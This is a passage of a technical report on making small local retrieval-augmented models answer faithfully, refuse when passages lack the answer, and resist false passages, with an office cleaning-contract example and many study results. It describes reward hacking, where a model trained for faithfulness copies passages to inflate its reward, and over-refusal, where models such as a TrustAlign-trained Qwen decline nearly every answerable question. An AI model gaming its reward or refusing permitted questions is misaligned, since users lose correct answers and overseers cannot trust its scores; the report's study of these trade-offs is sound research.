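Whether more refusals are worth accepting depends on what happens when the system gives no answer. A nurse with no doctor nearby may have nowhere else to turn. In the office, a refusal means someone spends five minutes with the cleaning contract, while an invented notice period could cost several months' fees. The office should therefore accept more refusals, and can prompt the model to refuse when the passages don't contain the answer.

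### Small open models in late 2026

Small models that anyone can download now include Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, Qwen3.5 with 2 or 4 billion parameters, Ministral 3 8B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, a model about ten times its size, on general benchmarks. But those benchmarks don't measure how well a model stays within the passages it is given.

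In *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Saad, Borrelli and colleagues (2026) compared how faithfully seven open models kept to their sources, using companies' reports on their environmental and social record. Average faithfulness ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. GLM-4.7-Flash scored highest, but it has 30 billion parameters and is too large for most laptops. Qwen3 4B agreed best with the reference answers, but scores on that measure ranged only from 0.39 to 0.45, a gap that could be chance with 100 questions. The team also generated the test material with Qwen3 4B, which may have favoured it.

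Faithfulness scores from different studies are hard to compare, partly because studies use the word differently. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public health questions, even the best model had only 64% of its answers pass the faithfulness test. Answers often failed because they included guidance from the passages that the question didn't call for, so an answer could fail even if everything in it came from the passages.

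The prompt can also change the result. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) tested small models on checking biomedical claims. With a plain instruction, adding passages lowered both of Qwen3.5 4B's scores, from 0.418 to 0.355 and from 0.429 to 0.402. With each of two prompts that had more structure, adding passages raised both scores. A published ranking is therefore most useful when the prompt behind it is similar to the builder's own.

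The office's 60 audit questions are too few to separate two fairly faithful models. At the rates Ren found with the final prompt, 60 answers would include about two unfaithful ones from Gemma 4 and four from Gemma 3n, and chance could easily produce that difference. A test would need roughly 700 answers from each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that small. But 60 questions are enough to reveal a larger problem, such as a model refusing to answer a third of the questions.

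### How training for grounded answers works

Training for grounded answers uses examples that each contain a question, some passages and the desired answer. For the office's contracts, a builder could prepare them like this:

1. Pick a passage, such as clause 14, and have a larger model write a question that it answers.
2. Search the collection with that question and keep some hard negatives, such as the window-cleaning contract's notice clause. Mix them with clause 14, varying their number and order so that the model doesn't learn to rely on the first passage.
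3. Write the desired answer, and quote the sentence that supports it word for word.
4. In some examples, remove clause 14 but leave the hard negatives. The desired answer now says that the documents don't give the notice period.
5. Train the model on most of the examples and keep the rest for testing. The test questions should include some with the answer in the passages and some without it.

There are two main ways to train on such examples. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the desired answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better ones more probable. A common algorithm for this, called GRPO, weights each answer by

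A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

where R is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all the answers to that prompt. A positive weight makes an answer more probable and a negative weight makes it less so.

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weight with a multi-stage reward. An answer earns 0.5 for following the required format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient. If the passages are sufficient, it earns more for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer.

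Suppose the model writes four answers to the example without clause 14. One says that the evidence is insufficient and scores 1.5, while the other three invent a notice period and score 0.5 each. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to say that the evidence is insufficient on similar prompts.

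### Training a model to quote

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, trained two very small models, Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B, to support their statements with literal quotations. They built 3.1 million examples from public documents, each with one to ten passages, and used Gemma 3 models to write the questions and answers. In early tests with a fixed number of passages per example, the model handled fewer passages badly and could invent the missing ones. The team therefore varied the number of passages and shuffled their order in half the examples.

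Before answering, the trained model writes a short analysis of the question and the passages, including whether the passages are sufficient. It then answers with quotations shortened to the relevant words. A quotation is easier to check than a passage number because a text search shows whether the words are in the source, though a person still has to decide whether they support the claim.

The main tests used HotpotQA and two similar question sets, and mixed the necessary passages with others that were often irrelevant. On HotpotQA, the Pleias models did about as well as the best models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. But only the correctness of the final answer was graded, so a response with an invented quotation could still get full marks.

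Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, tested whether a model would learn to cite its sources without being rewarded for it. They trained B1ade-1B, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, on 2.2 million examples and rewarded it only for how closely its wording matched the reference answer. After training, 42.4% of its answers mentioned their source, compared with 36.9% of the training examples.

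This is weak evidence that the model learned to ground its answers. The paper acknowledges that the untrained Llama may already have cited sources. Most of the mentions were also vague, since only 2.8% of the answers cited a specific passage. Only 38.8% of the model's direct quotations were accurate.

With passages from a real search, an AI judge rated the trained model, B1ade, slightly higher than the original Llama for faithfulness (0.681 against 0.639) but lower for correctness (0.541 against 0.636) and on average (0.654 against 0.684). The drop in correctness was more than twice the gain in faithfulness. The 10.8% improvement that the paper reports is relative to the team's earlier model, which was built on a different base.

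Another approach is to add citations after the model has written its answer. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes five adapters that IBM released for its Granite 3.2 8B model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters loaded alongside a model, and training it changes only those parameters.

The citation adapter takes a finished answer and lists the passage sentences that support each sentence of the answer. IBM trained it on artificial conversations based on public documents. For answers written by Llama 3.1 70B, the adapter scored between 62 and 75 out of 100 on four sets of long documents, while Llama's own citations scored between 26 and 62. On an easier test that required identifying only the right passage, both scored about 60. The adapter can add citations to any model's answers, but an office that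 uses Gemma would have to run Granite as well.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal examples need passages that are on the right topic but lack the answer. Langlais and colleagues made theirs by replacing the question with a random one in about 5% of their examples, so the passages were about something else. This may be why their model still fails on harder cases. Given passages about the life of the chess player Magnus Carlsen and asked who his wife was, it described his career instead of saying that the passages didn't mention her.

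Zhao and colleagues used several retrievers to find distracting passages that resembled the question. They tested the trained models on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and on HotpotQA, and separately scored questions with and without sufficient evidence. The table includes two models trained by other methods, ARENA and TrustAlign.

| Model | Test | Right answers when the evidence was there | Refusals or warnings when it wasn't |
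|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | QASPER | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRACE | QASPER | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | HotpotQA | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRACE | HotpotQA | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | HotpotQA | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | HotpotQA | 88.9% | 44.6% |
| ARENA 8B | HotpotQA | 87.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, TrustAlign | HotpotQA | 11.5% | 96.6% |

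ARENA's reward doesn't account for missing evidence, and its 8B model never refused. TrustAlign produced a model that refused almost everything. A test has to measure both right answers and refusals to catch both faults. GRACE gave Qwen a better balance between answering and refusing, but it halved Llama's rate of correct refusals on HotpotQA. The test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, so the gains may be smaller on an office's documents.

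IBM's answerability adapter labels a question answerable or unanswerable from the retrieved passages before the model writes anything, so the system can skip the generator if the evidence is missing. IBM trained it on conversations about government documents, some with the answer in the passages and some without. With five passages from a real search, the adapter raised the share of unanswerable questions that the system recognised as unanswerable from 8% to 37%, but the share of answerable questions that it treated as answerable fell from 97% to 88%.

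Suppose an office asks 100 questions, and the retrieved passages contain no answer to 10 of them. At these rates, the adapter would prevent about three unsupported answers and cause about eight needless refusals. It would be worth using only if an unsupported answer did nearly three times as much harm as a needless refusal. If 30 of the questions had no answer, it would prevent about nine unsupported answers and cause about six needless refusals. The two counts are equal when about 24% of the questions have no answer.

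In IBM's other tests, the adapter recognised 68% and 89% of unanswerable questions. The 37% figure is probably the better guide for a local assistant, because it comes from passages that a real retriever returned.

*Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) adapted a Nemotron model to answer from Greek documents, and here too refusal improved less than answering. Training raised the share of answerable questions the model got right from 28.7% to 64.3%, but it still refused only 30.5% of the unanswerable ones, up from 1.2%.

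### Training a model to ignore a false passage

Lee, Lin and Tan (2025), in *Finetune-RAG*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that each contained one true passage and one fictitious one. GPT-4o, a large commercial model, wrote the fictitious passages and the desired answers, using only the true passages for the answers. Of the 1,653 examples, a tenth were used for testing.

Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 98.2% (from 127 to 162 of 165 answers). An answer counted as accurate if it contained no details from outside the true passage, even if it was incomplete.

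The model may have learned to recognise how GPT-4o writes fictitious passages instead of judging which passage is more plausible. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial passages may differ from real errors. If a scanned contract is misread as 80 days instead of 30, the rest of its wording is unchanged, so the writing style wouldn't reveal the error. Every test prompt also had exactly one true passage, so the test doesn't show what the model does when the only passage it receives is false.

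### When the reward encourages copying

Rewarding faithfulness directly can have side effects. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. It can be written as

R = s_own + c × (s_copied − s_own)

where c is the share of sentences copied from the passages, and s_own and s_copied are the shares of the model's own sentences and of its copied sentences that the passages support. Copied sentences nearly always pass. Suppose the passages support 80% of the model's own sentences and 98% of the copied ones. If the model copies 20% of its sentences, the reward is 0.836. If it copies 80%, the reward is 0.944, although its own writing is no more reliable than before.

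The same thing happened when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward. The reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8% and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The answers also contained fewer of the expected facts, with exact match falling from 45.5% to 27.6%. Adding a penalty for copying led the model to refuse 64.5% of the questions.

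One solution is to score each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. The tests covered four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of questions. In the median case, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

Copying from the source is sometimes appropriate. The text of clause 14, for example, is probably the best answer to a question about the notice period. Copying becomes a problem when the answer must combine several passages, or when the copied sentence is true but doesn't answer the question.

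### What the tests include

A high score may say nothing about missing or false passages, because many of the tests include neither:

| Method | Tests missing evidence? | Tests false passages? | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias-RAG (Langlais and colleagues) | Only in an informal check | No | A right final answer |
| B1ade (Subramanian and colleagues) | Not deliberately | No | A right answer in the standard tests; correctness, completeness, coherence and faithfulness with real retrieval |
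| Finetune-RAG (Lee and colleagues) | No | Yes, one in every prompt | No details from outside the true passage |
| IBM's answerability adapter (Danilevsky and colleagues) | Yes | No | Recognising whether the passages contain the answer |
| IBM's citation adapter (Danilevsky and colleagues) | Not deliberately | No | Citing the text that supports each statement |
| GRACE (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | No | Right answers when the evidence is there, and refusals or warnings when it isn't |
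| Credit for each sentence (Pham and colleagues) | Not deliberately | No | Supported sentences in the model's own words |

None of the methods was tested on missing and false passages together. Training that improves one behaviour can damage another, so a builder who adopts a trained model should compare it with the original both on questions where the passage is missing and on questions where it is false. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, refused too often on HotpotQA before GRACE training and too rarely afterwards.

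## When the passages do not contain the answer

A retriever returns its best few passages for every question, including questions that the collection can't answer. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold a page. With retrieval, the generator, or another part of the system before it, has to detect that the answer is missing. Small models almost always detect this in some tests, but in others they answer more than half of the questions they should decline.

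### One question and three kinds of gap

Suppose someone in the office asks, "How much notice do we have to give to cancel the cleaning contract, and where do we send it?" Clause 14 of the contract sets the notice period at 30 days. Clause 19 requires notices to go by post to the supplier's registered office. If the retriever misses one or both clauses, the prompt can have any of these gaps:

| Gap | Passages in the prompt | How a model might fill the gap |
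|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | The parking rota, the alarm memo and the printer lease | "Cleaning contracts usually require 30 days' notice, sent to the supplier in writing." |
| On topic, but no answer | The price list, the cleaning rota and a clause giving the supplier 14 days to report damage | "You must give the supplier 14 days' notice." |
| Part of the answer | Clause 14, the cleaning rota and a price list with the sales team's email address | "You must give 30 days' written notice by email to the sales team." |

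All three replies contain unsupported additions. When the passages are irrelevant, the model uses what it learned about contracts in training. Its answer of 30 days happens to be right, but nobody in the office can tell. When the passages are on topic, the model can use a detail that belongs to something else. The number 14 does appear in the cited passage, so a quick check may not catch the error.

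The partial answer is probably the most dangerous, because anyone who checks the citation will find the 30 days in clause 14 and may then trust the email address too. The firm would then send a notice that doesn't count.

A model can also give a vague answer when the passages are thin, as MAM-AI's did when its passages named no drug for severe vomiting in pregnancy. Ren expects this of a faithful small model, which doesn't fill in details from its training the way a larger one can. A vague answer contains no invented details, but the user can't tell whether the guidelines lack the drug names or the search missed them.

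### The definition of sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave researchers a precise way to describe these gaps. By their definition, passages C are sufficient for a question Q if

at least one answer A′ to Q is plausible, given what C contains.

To be sufficient context, a passage must give an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but the answer doesn't have to be true. If the software misreads the notice period in a scan as 80 days, the resulting text is still sufficient context for a question about the notice period. Applying this definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a system can use it on real questions while it is running.

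The context is insufficient when it lacks a fact needed to connect it to the answer. A passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to determine Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes enough if another passage mentions Ali's train journey from Paris to Marseille. Context is also insufficient when the passages contradict each other or are inconclusive.

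Joren and colleagues labelled by hand whether the passages for 115 questions were sufficient to answer them, and included many passages that named the right people or places without giving the answer. They then looked for a model to do the labelling, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large commercial model, agreed with the human labels in 93.0% of cases after seeing one worked example. Searching the passages for the text of the reference answer agreed with the human labels in 80.9% of cases. Pandey chose gold passages by that kind of text search, and in this test 13% of the passages the search would have accepted were insufficient.

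Even in standard test sets, the passages often lack the information needed to answer the question. Gemini labeled the passages insufficient for 55.4% of a sample from MuSiQue, a test set whose questions each require two to four facts.

### Wrong answers where the model should have declined

The hand-labelled set has 52 questions with insufficient context. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest model in the main tests, answered 18 of them wrongly (34.6%), declined 29 (55.8%) and got 5 right. The four other models, all large commercial ones, answered between 15.4% and 40.4% wrongly. On most of the larger question sets, Gemma gave many more wrong answers than the others.

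A model with 27 billion parameters is more than three times the size limit for small models in this report. Joren and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model only in a side experiment on training. Before training, it answered 59.4% of the MuSiQue questions wrongly and declined 11.8%, counting questions with sufficient and insufficient context together. To make it decline more often, they then trained it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer in a fifth of the cases, all with insufficient context. After training, it declined only 2.2% of the questions.

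Retrieval seems to make models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Text on the right subject may make a model more likely to answer, whether or not the text helps.

The large models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context, depending on the model and the question set. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, sometimes a passage supplied the one fact they lacked, and sometimes they had a good chance of guessing, as with yes-or-no questions. A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers, though an office asking about its own contracts would lose far fewer.

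### Three tests of small models, with very different results

These results come from 2024 models, only one of which would fit on a typical laptop. In three later studies, researchers told small models to decline when the passages lacked the answer. Setiawan used the short factual questions described earlier. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions about invented companies and people, so that no model could answer from memory, and then removed the evidence to make unanswerable versions. Chen and colleagues drew 600 questions from six collections, half with sufficient passages and half with insufficient ones.

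| Study and models | Passages when the answer is missing | How the model declines | Unanswerable questions it answers | Answerable questions it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setiawan, three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters | Related passages, with all the evidence removed | By writing "abstain" in a separate field | 0% to 1.0% | 20.7% on average |
| Itai and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Passages that share keywords with the question, nearly always with all the evidence removed | In its own words | 17% in English, 40% in Japanese | 22% in English, 20% in Japanese |
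| Chen and colleagues, nine models of up to 8 billion parameters | Passages with part of the evidence, or passages that answer a similar question | By replying "unanswerable" | 54% to 99% | 0.3% to 30% |

The last column varies much less than the one before it. A small model told to decline unanswerable questions will often also decline about a fifth of the questions it could have answered, whether or not it catches the unanswerable ones. Qwen3-0.6B declined 29.7% of the answerable questions, more than any other model Chen and colleagues tested, and still answered 53.7% of the unanswerable ones.

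Differences between models can't explain the whole range, because results for the same model also vary between tests. Llama 3.1 8B answered at most 0.9% of the unanswerable questions in Setiawan's test and 17% in the English version of Itai and colleagues' test. In Zhao and colleagues' work on training models to refuse, it failed to decline about 11% without that training.

The kind of gap probably matters most. Setiawan removed every supporting passage and rejected any replacement that contained the answer's text. For a question about who sang a song, the model has to detect that no passage names the song's singer. Chen and colleagues deliberately left in material that looks like an answer. Their example is the question "When was Parasite's director born?", which needs one passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another giving his birth year. If a passage about a 2019 award replaces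 the one with the birth year, the prompt still contains the film, the director and a year.

The separate field may also help. In Setiawan's format, the model has to write "answer" or "abstain" before anything else, and the software allows no other word. A model writing freely doesn't have to make that choice first, and once it has begun with "You must give", a number is a much more likely continuation than a refusal. Setiawan also ran a prompt with the field but without the instruction to abstain, and Llama and Qwen still answered no more than 3.6% of the unanswerable questions. That prompt did tell them to use only the passages, so the low rate can't be attributed to the field alone.

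The wording of the prompt matters more for some models than for others. Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions without the instruction to abstain, and 1.0% with it.

Giving models a fixed set of refusal codes does not guarantee correct refusals either. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) let models answer or pick a code for one of six defects, such as missing information, a contradiction or a false assumption in the question. OLMo 2 models gave the right refusal for only 5.1% to 19.3% of the defective prompts, and accuracy rose from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion one. Older Qwen models stayed below 17% at every size. This is a harder test because a refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, and models tended to choose "missing information" whatever the defect was. Refusing was comparatively easy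 for every model when information really was missing, which fits Setiawan's result.

None of these studies changed one feature at a time. Testing Setiawan's field on Chen and colleagues' questions would show how much the field contributes. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the passages only partly cover, found that an instruction to stay with the passages had an effect consistent with Setiawan's results. By contrast, *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tested 16 models and found that the smaller ones tended to answer every time, while the larger ones tended to refuse too often.

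For now, a builder can expect a clear instruction and a decision field to catch most questions where the search finds nothing useful. The 1% figure may not hold for near misses, such as a damage clause that mentions "14 days".

### What an instruction to decline costs

In Setiawan's results, when the prompt contained only good passages, the three models answered 91.7% of the questions without the instruction and 79.3% with it. In 378 of 3,000 cases, a model answered without the instruction but declined with it. About 205 of those lost answers had been wrong, and about 173 had been right. The instruction therefore removed about seven wrong answers and six right ones for every 100 answerable questions.

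Phi-4-mini accounted for most of the loss. The instruction stopped the model's unsupported answers, but on Natural Questions it also cut the share of answerable questions the model answered from 89.0% to 56.2%.

When some passages are distracting, the instruction makes models decline more of the questions they could otherwise answer. Setiawan took the questions that each model could answer from good passages and replaced two of the five passages with hard negatives. The models declined 8.7% of these questions with the instruction, compared with 2.2% without it. Asking them to reason about the passages before deciding raised the figure to 11.5%. Reasoning also cut the rate of unsupported answers to zero, but that rate was already very low.

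Large models face the same trade-off. Among the models Muhamed and colleagues tested, those that answered fewer of the questions they should have declined tended to refuse more of the questions they should have answered (the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78). GPT-4o made the first error only 4.3% of the time but the second more than 60% of the time.

### Checking the passages before the model answers

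A separate check, which works with any generator, can judge whether the passages are sufficient before the generator starts. The simplest check is to ask a language model, but small models do this badly. When Chen and colleagues gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters the prompt from the original sufficient-context study, it rated the sufficient passages above the insufficient ones in only 54.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A large commercial model did so in 78.4% of pairs.

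Chen and colleagues built a check called RINSE out of three small components, each aimed at a different kind of gap:

1. The first splits the question into overlapping pieces of four word pieces each and looks for the best match for each piece. For the question about the cleaning contract, it should find nothing that matches "where do we send it".
2. The second is a small model trained to extract answers. It compares the best answer it can find in any passage with the option that there is none.
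3. The third passes the question and the top five passages through a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. It doesn't ask for an answer, but measures whether the model's internal numbers resemble those it produced for sufficient passages in training.

The total is

s = Σ (h − c − μ) / σ

where h is a component's raw score and c is the part of that score expected from the number of passages alone. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training examples and put the three components on the same scale.

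RINSE ranked the sufficient passages higher in 83.7% of pairs. It took 36.5 milliseconds per question, but ran on a data-centre graphics card, which laptops don't have.

The gain was much smaller when RINSE was used to decide whether a generator should answer. Placed in front of twelve generators, it reduced the share of unanswerable questions they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced the share of answerable questions they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. Ranking two sets of passages for similar questions is easier than finding one cut-off that works for every question.

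If the passages lacked the answer to 10 of the office's 100 questions, RINSE would at these rates prevent about one unsupported answer and cause about seven needless refusals. IBM's answerability adapter would strike a better balance, preventing about three unsupported answers and causing about eight needless refusals. RINSE would prevent as many unsupported answers as it caused needless refusals only if about 38% of the questions had no answer in the passages. An office with that many gaps should probably add documents first.

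*Knowing Before Answering* describes a check that may take less computation. In all 16 models, a simple classifier could reliably distinguish sufficient, insufficient and contradictory passages by reading the model's internal numbers at one middle layer. So a model may contain this information even when it goes on to answer wrongly. A builder would need software that gives access to those numbers, and labelled examples to train the classifier.

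### A cut-off on the search score

The retriever already scores every passage, so a system could decline to answer whenever the scores are low. Ren tested this on MAM-AI with 6,228 pairs of Kenyan questions and retrieved passages that a language model had graded for relevance.

The usual measure for such a score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant passage scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. EmbeddingGemma's cosine similarity reached 0.72, below the 0.80 that Ren gives as a rule of thumb for a usable cut-off. The gap between the top passage's score and the others' did worse, at 0.57.

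The effect is easier to see with 1,000 retrieved passages. About 200 of them would be complete and specific enough to earn a grade of at least 5 out of 6. Ren's rates for three cut-offs then give roughly these numbers:

| Lowest cosine similarity allowed | Passages kept | Complete passages among them | Complete passages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 700 | 182 | 18 |
| 0.55 | 360 | 124 | 76 |
| 0.60 | 110 | 45 | 155 |

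With a cut-off of 0.55, the system keeps 360 passages, 236 of which lack a complete answer, and discards 76 of the 200 that have one. If each question had exactly one complete passage and the system declined whenever it discarded that passage, it would wrongly decline about 38% of answerable questions. The real share would be lower for questions with several complete passages. With a cut-off of 0.60, the system discards more than three quarters of the complete passages, and most of the passages it keeps are still incomplete.

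The cut-off doesn't exclude near misses because they are also on the right subject. The damage clause, like the notice clause, mentions the cleaning company and a number of days.

Ren had wanted the cut-off for a slightly different purpose, to switch retrieval off when it was likely to make the answer worse. In a separate run with Gemma 3n and the original prompt, Ren checked whether the score predicted which of 300 answers retrieval would improve. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Choosing perfectly whether to use retrieval for each question would have raised key-fact recall from 29.7% to 35.4%. Ren didn't repeat this test with MAM-AI's final model and prompt, which might behave differently.

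A very low cut-off may still be useful for questions unrelated to the collection, such as a request for a pancake recipe. The builder can set it just below the lowest score that any useful passage received in the audit.

### Using the model's own confidence

If a model could estimate the chance that its answer was right, deciding when to decline would be simple. Let p be that chance, and suppose a wrong answer does H times as much harm as a needless refusal. The system should answer only if

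p > H / (1 + H)

If an invented notice period does four times as much harm as a refusal, the model would have to be more than 80% sure before answering.

A confidence threshold works only if the confidence is accurate, and it usually isn't. When Muhamed and colleagues asked large models to state their confidence, more than 73% of the responses had the highest possible rating, so most questions would pass any threshold, although only 40% to 69% of the responses were correct. Chen and colleagues tested four methods that judge a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer after the model has written it. On questions about invented news events, these methods scored the sufficient passages higher in only 50.3% to 52.0% of pairs, because the model was just as confident without the evidence.

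Another option is to ask several times and see whether the answers agree. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined three signals into one score:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three answers that agree, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that also appear in the passages. The system declines to answer if S is above 0.55.

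A mistake that the model repeats every time passes this test. Suppose the model is given the damage clause and outputs "14 days" all three times, so A is 1. If P is 0.8 and C is 0.5, S is 0.23, and the system gives the user this wrong answer.

Hintsanen's results show the same weakness. Ten of the 50 test questions came with passages on the right topic that lacked the answer. GPT-4o-mini answered three of these with no safeguard, two with the score alone, and none with an instruction to decline. Of the ten answerable questions, it wrongly declined none with the score alone, one with the instruction, and one with both. These numbers are tiny, and the test included no small local model.

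The score did better when there were no passages. On 100 such questions, GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62 when it had just the instruction, but all 100 with the score. This may matter for small models that follow instructions poorly, but the system can detect that passages are missing without calling a model.

Joren and colleagues combined the model's confidence with a check on whether the passages were sufficient. They had Gemma write 20 answers to each question and judge five times whether its answer was correct. A second model, with 24 billion parameters, labelled the passages sufficient or insufficient. A logistic regression combined these signals into a probability that the answer was wrong, and the system declined to answer when that probability exceeded a chosen limit.

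Systems that can decline to answer are judged on coverage, the share of questions they answer, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it answers only 70 and gets 60% of them right, it gives 42 right answers and 28 wrong ones. It has avoided 22 wrong answers but made 8 false abstentions, declining questions it would have got right.

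Adding the sufficiency label to the confidence score raised Gemma's selective accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10 points when the system answered only the questions it was surest of. On MuSiQue the label made no difference. The method is also far too slow and needs far too much memory for a local assistant. On Ren's tablet, 20 answers would take about 14 minutes at 43 seconds each, and the second model wouldn't fit in memory.

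### Declining only the part that is missing

When the passages answer only part of a question, the model needs more options than "answer" and "abstain". Suppose a user asks how to give notice, and the prompt contains clause 14, which sets the 30-day notice period, but not clause 19, which gives the address. If the model abstains, the user doesn't learn the notice period, but if it tries to answer in full, it may invent an address. A better reply would be, "You must give 30 days' written notice (1). The passages I found don't include the address to send it to."

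A builder can let the model report which parts of a question the passages don't answer by giving it a field for each part, with "not found" as an allowed value. A "not found" may be wrong when the answer is in a long table. When Itai and colleagues split a large table across several passages and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to find the relevant data, and they often declined to answer although every piece was in the prompt.

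The wording of a refusal also matters. "The passages don't give an address" describes what the search found, while "The contract doesn't specify an address" is a claim about the contract, and here it is false. *DeclineCraft* (2026) separates ordinary refusals from premise denials, in which the model rejects an assumption behind the question. With a single search, premise denials made up 13.8% of the responses to unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false assumption, but three passages can rarely prove that a contract lacks a clause. It is safer for the program, rather than the model, to write the refusal and link to the closest passages, so that the user can look in the right document.

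The office can test all this with the hand-picked passages for the 60 audit questions. The builder runs each question with the complete evidence, then with the key passage replaced by the next one in the ranking, and then with no evidence. Two-part questions get a fourth run with evidence for only one part. Refusals in the first run are false abstentions, and any detail in the later runs that the remaining passages don't support is an unsupported addition. If a new prompt or check reduces the additions, the first run shows how many good answers it also prevents.

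## When a passage is false

A retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a false passage can match as well as a true one. If the software misreads the notice period in clause 14 as 80 days, the clause keeps the same BM25 score for a question about cancelling the cleaning contract, because the question doesn't contain the number. The clause's embedding hardly changes either. A reranker receives only the question and the passage, so it can't check the notice period against the signed contract.

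A false passage can even rank above the true one. A memo headed "How much notice to cancel the cleaning contract?" resembles the question more closely than clause 14 does, even if the memo gives the wrong number. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, recall that in May 2024 a search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce. The answer was faithful to a page the search had found, but that page was a joke in a forum thread.

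### From models that ignored passages to models that believe them

Early research worried about the opposite problem, that models ignored what they retrieved. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, devised a test that researchers still use. They took a passage that answered a question and replaced the answer with another of the same type, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. For questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, they calculated

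M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of replies with the original answer and p_s the share with the substitute. A high M means that the model relies on its memory. Models trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and M rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. But Longpre and colleagues had trained these models on questions like the ones in the test, and the models returned to the original answer most often on questions they had already seen.

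*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models often kept their own answer over a contradicting passage because the passage had been crudely edited. Swapping one name for another can make London the capital of the USA while leaving the Washington Monument there. When ChatGPT wrote a whole new passage supporting the other answer, models nearly always accepted it. Given two such passages and no others, three models with 7 billion parameters kept their own answer only 1.7% to 2.6% of the time on one set of questions. The models' own answers were often wrong, so accepting the passage was sometimes an improvement, but they accepted false passages just as readily.

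Newer and larger models follow a false passage even when it isn't persuasive. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 questions, for example naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When Claude and GPT-5.5 had already given their own answer before seeing the sentence, they still switched about 85% of the time. In that setup, all five models tested resisted more when the fact was well known, but very few people know a detail like the notice period in one office's cleaning contract.

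### One false passage among five

None of these studies tested whether a small model would decline to answer. Setiawan's benchmark, whose results for good and missing passages were discussed earlier, was designed mainly to test this. It gives Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B the same questions under four conditions, with five passage slots in each prompt.

| Condition | What fills the five places | Proper response |
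|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Gold passages, repeated if necessary | Answer |
| Degraded | Gold passages in three places, hard negatives in two | Answer |
| Missing | Five hard negatives | Abstain |
| Misleading | One gold passage with a false answer edited in, and four hard negatives | Abstain |

A program made the misleading passages by replacing the right answer with something of the same type from elsewhere in the collection, such as one person's name with another's. It shifted years by 10, 20 or 30 and other numbers by 10% to 30%. For a question about who sang a certain song, it replaced Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's in a passage about the singer but kept her birthplace, New Orleans, and birth year, 1942. It changed every mention of the answer and rejected any passage in which the right answer remained. This worked for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

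Setiawan compared five policies:

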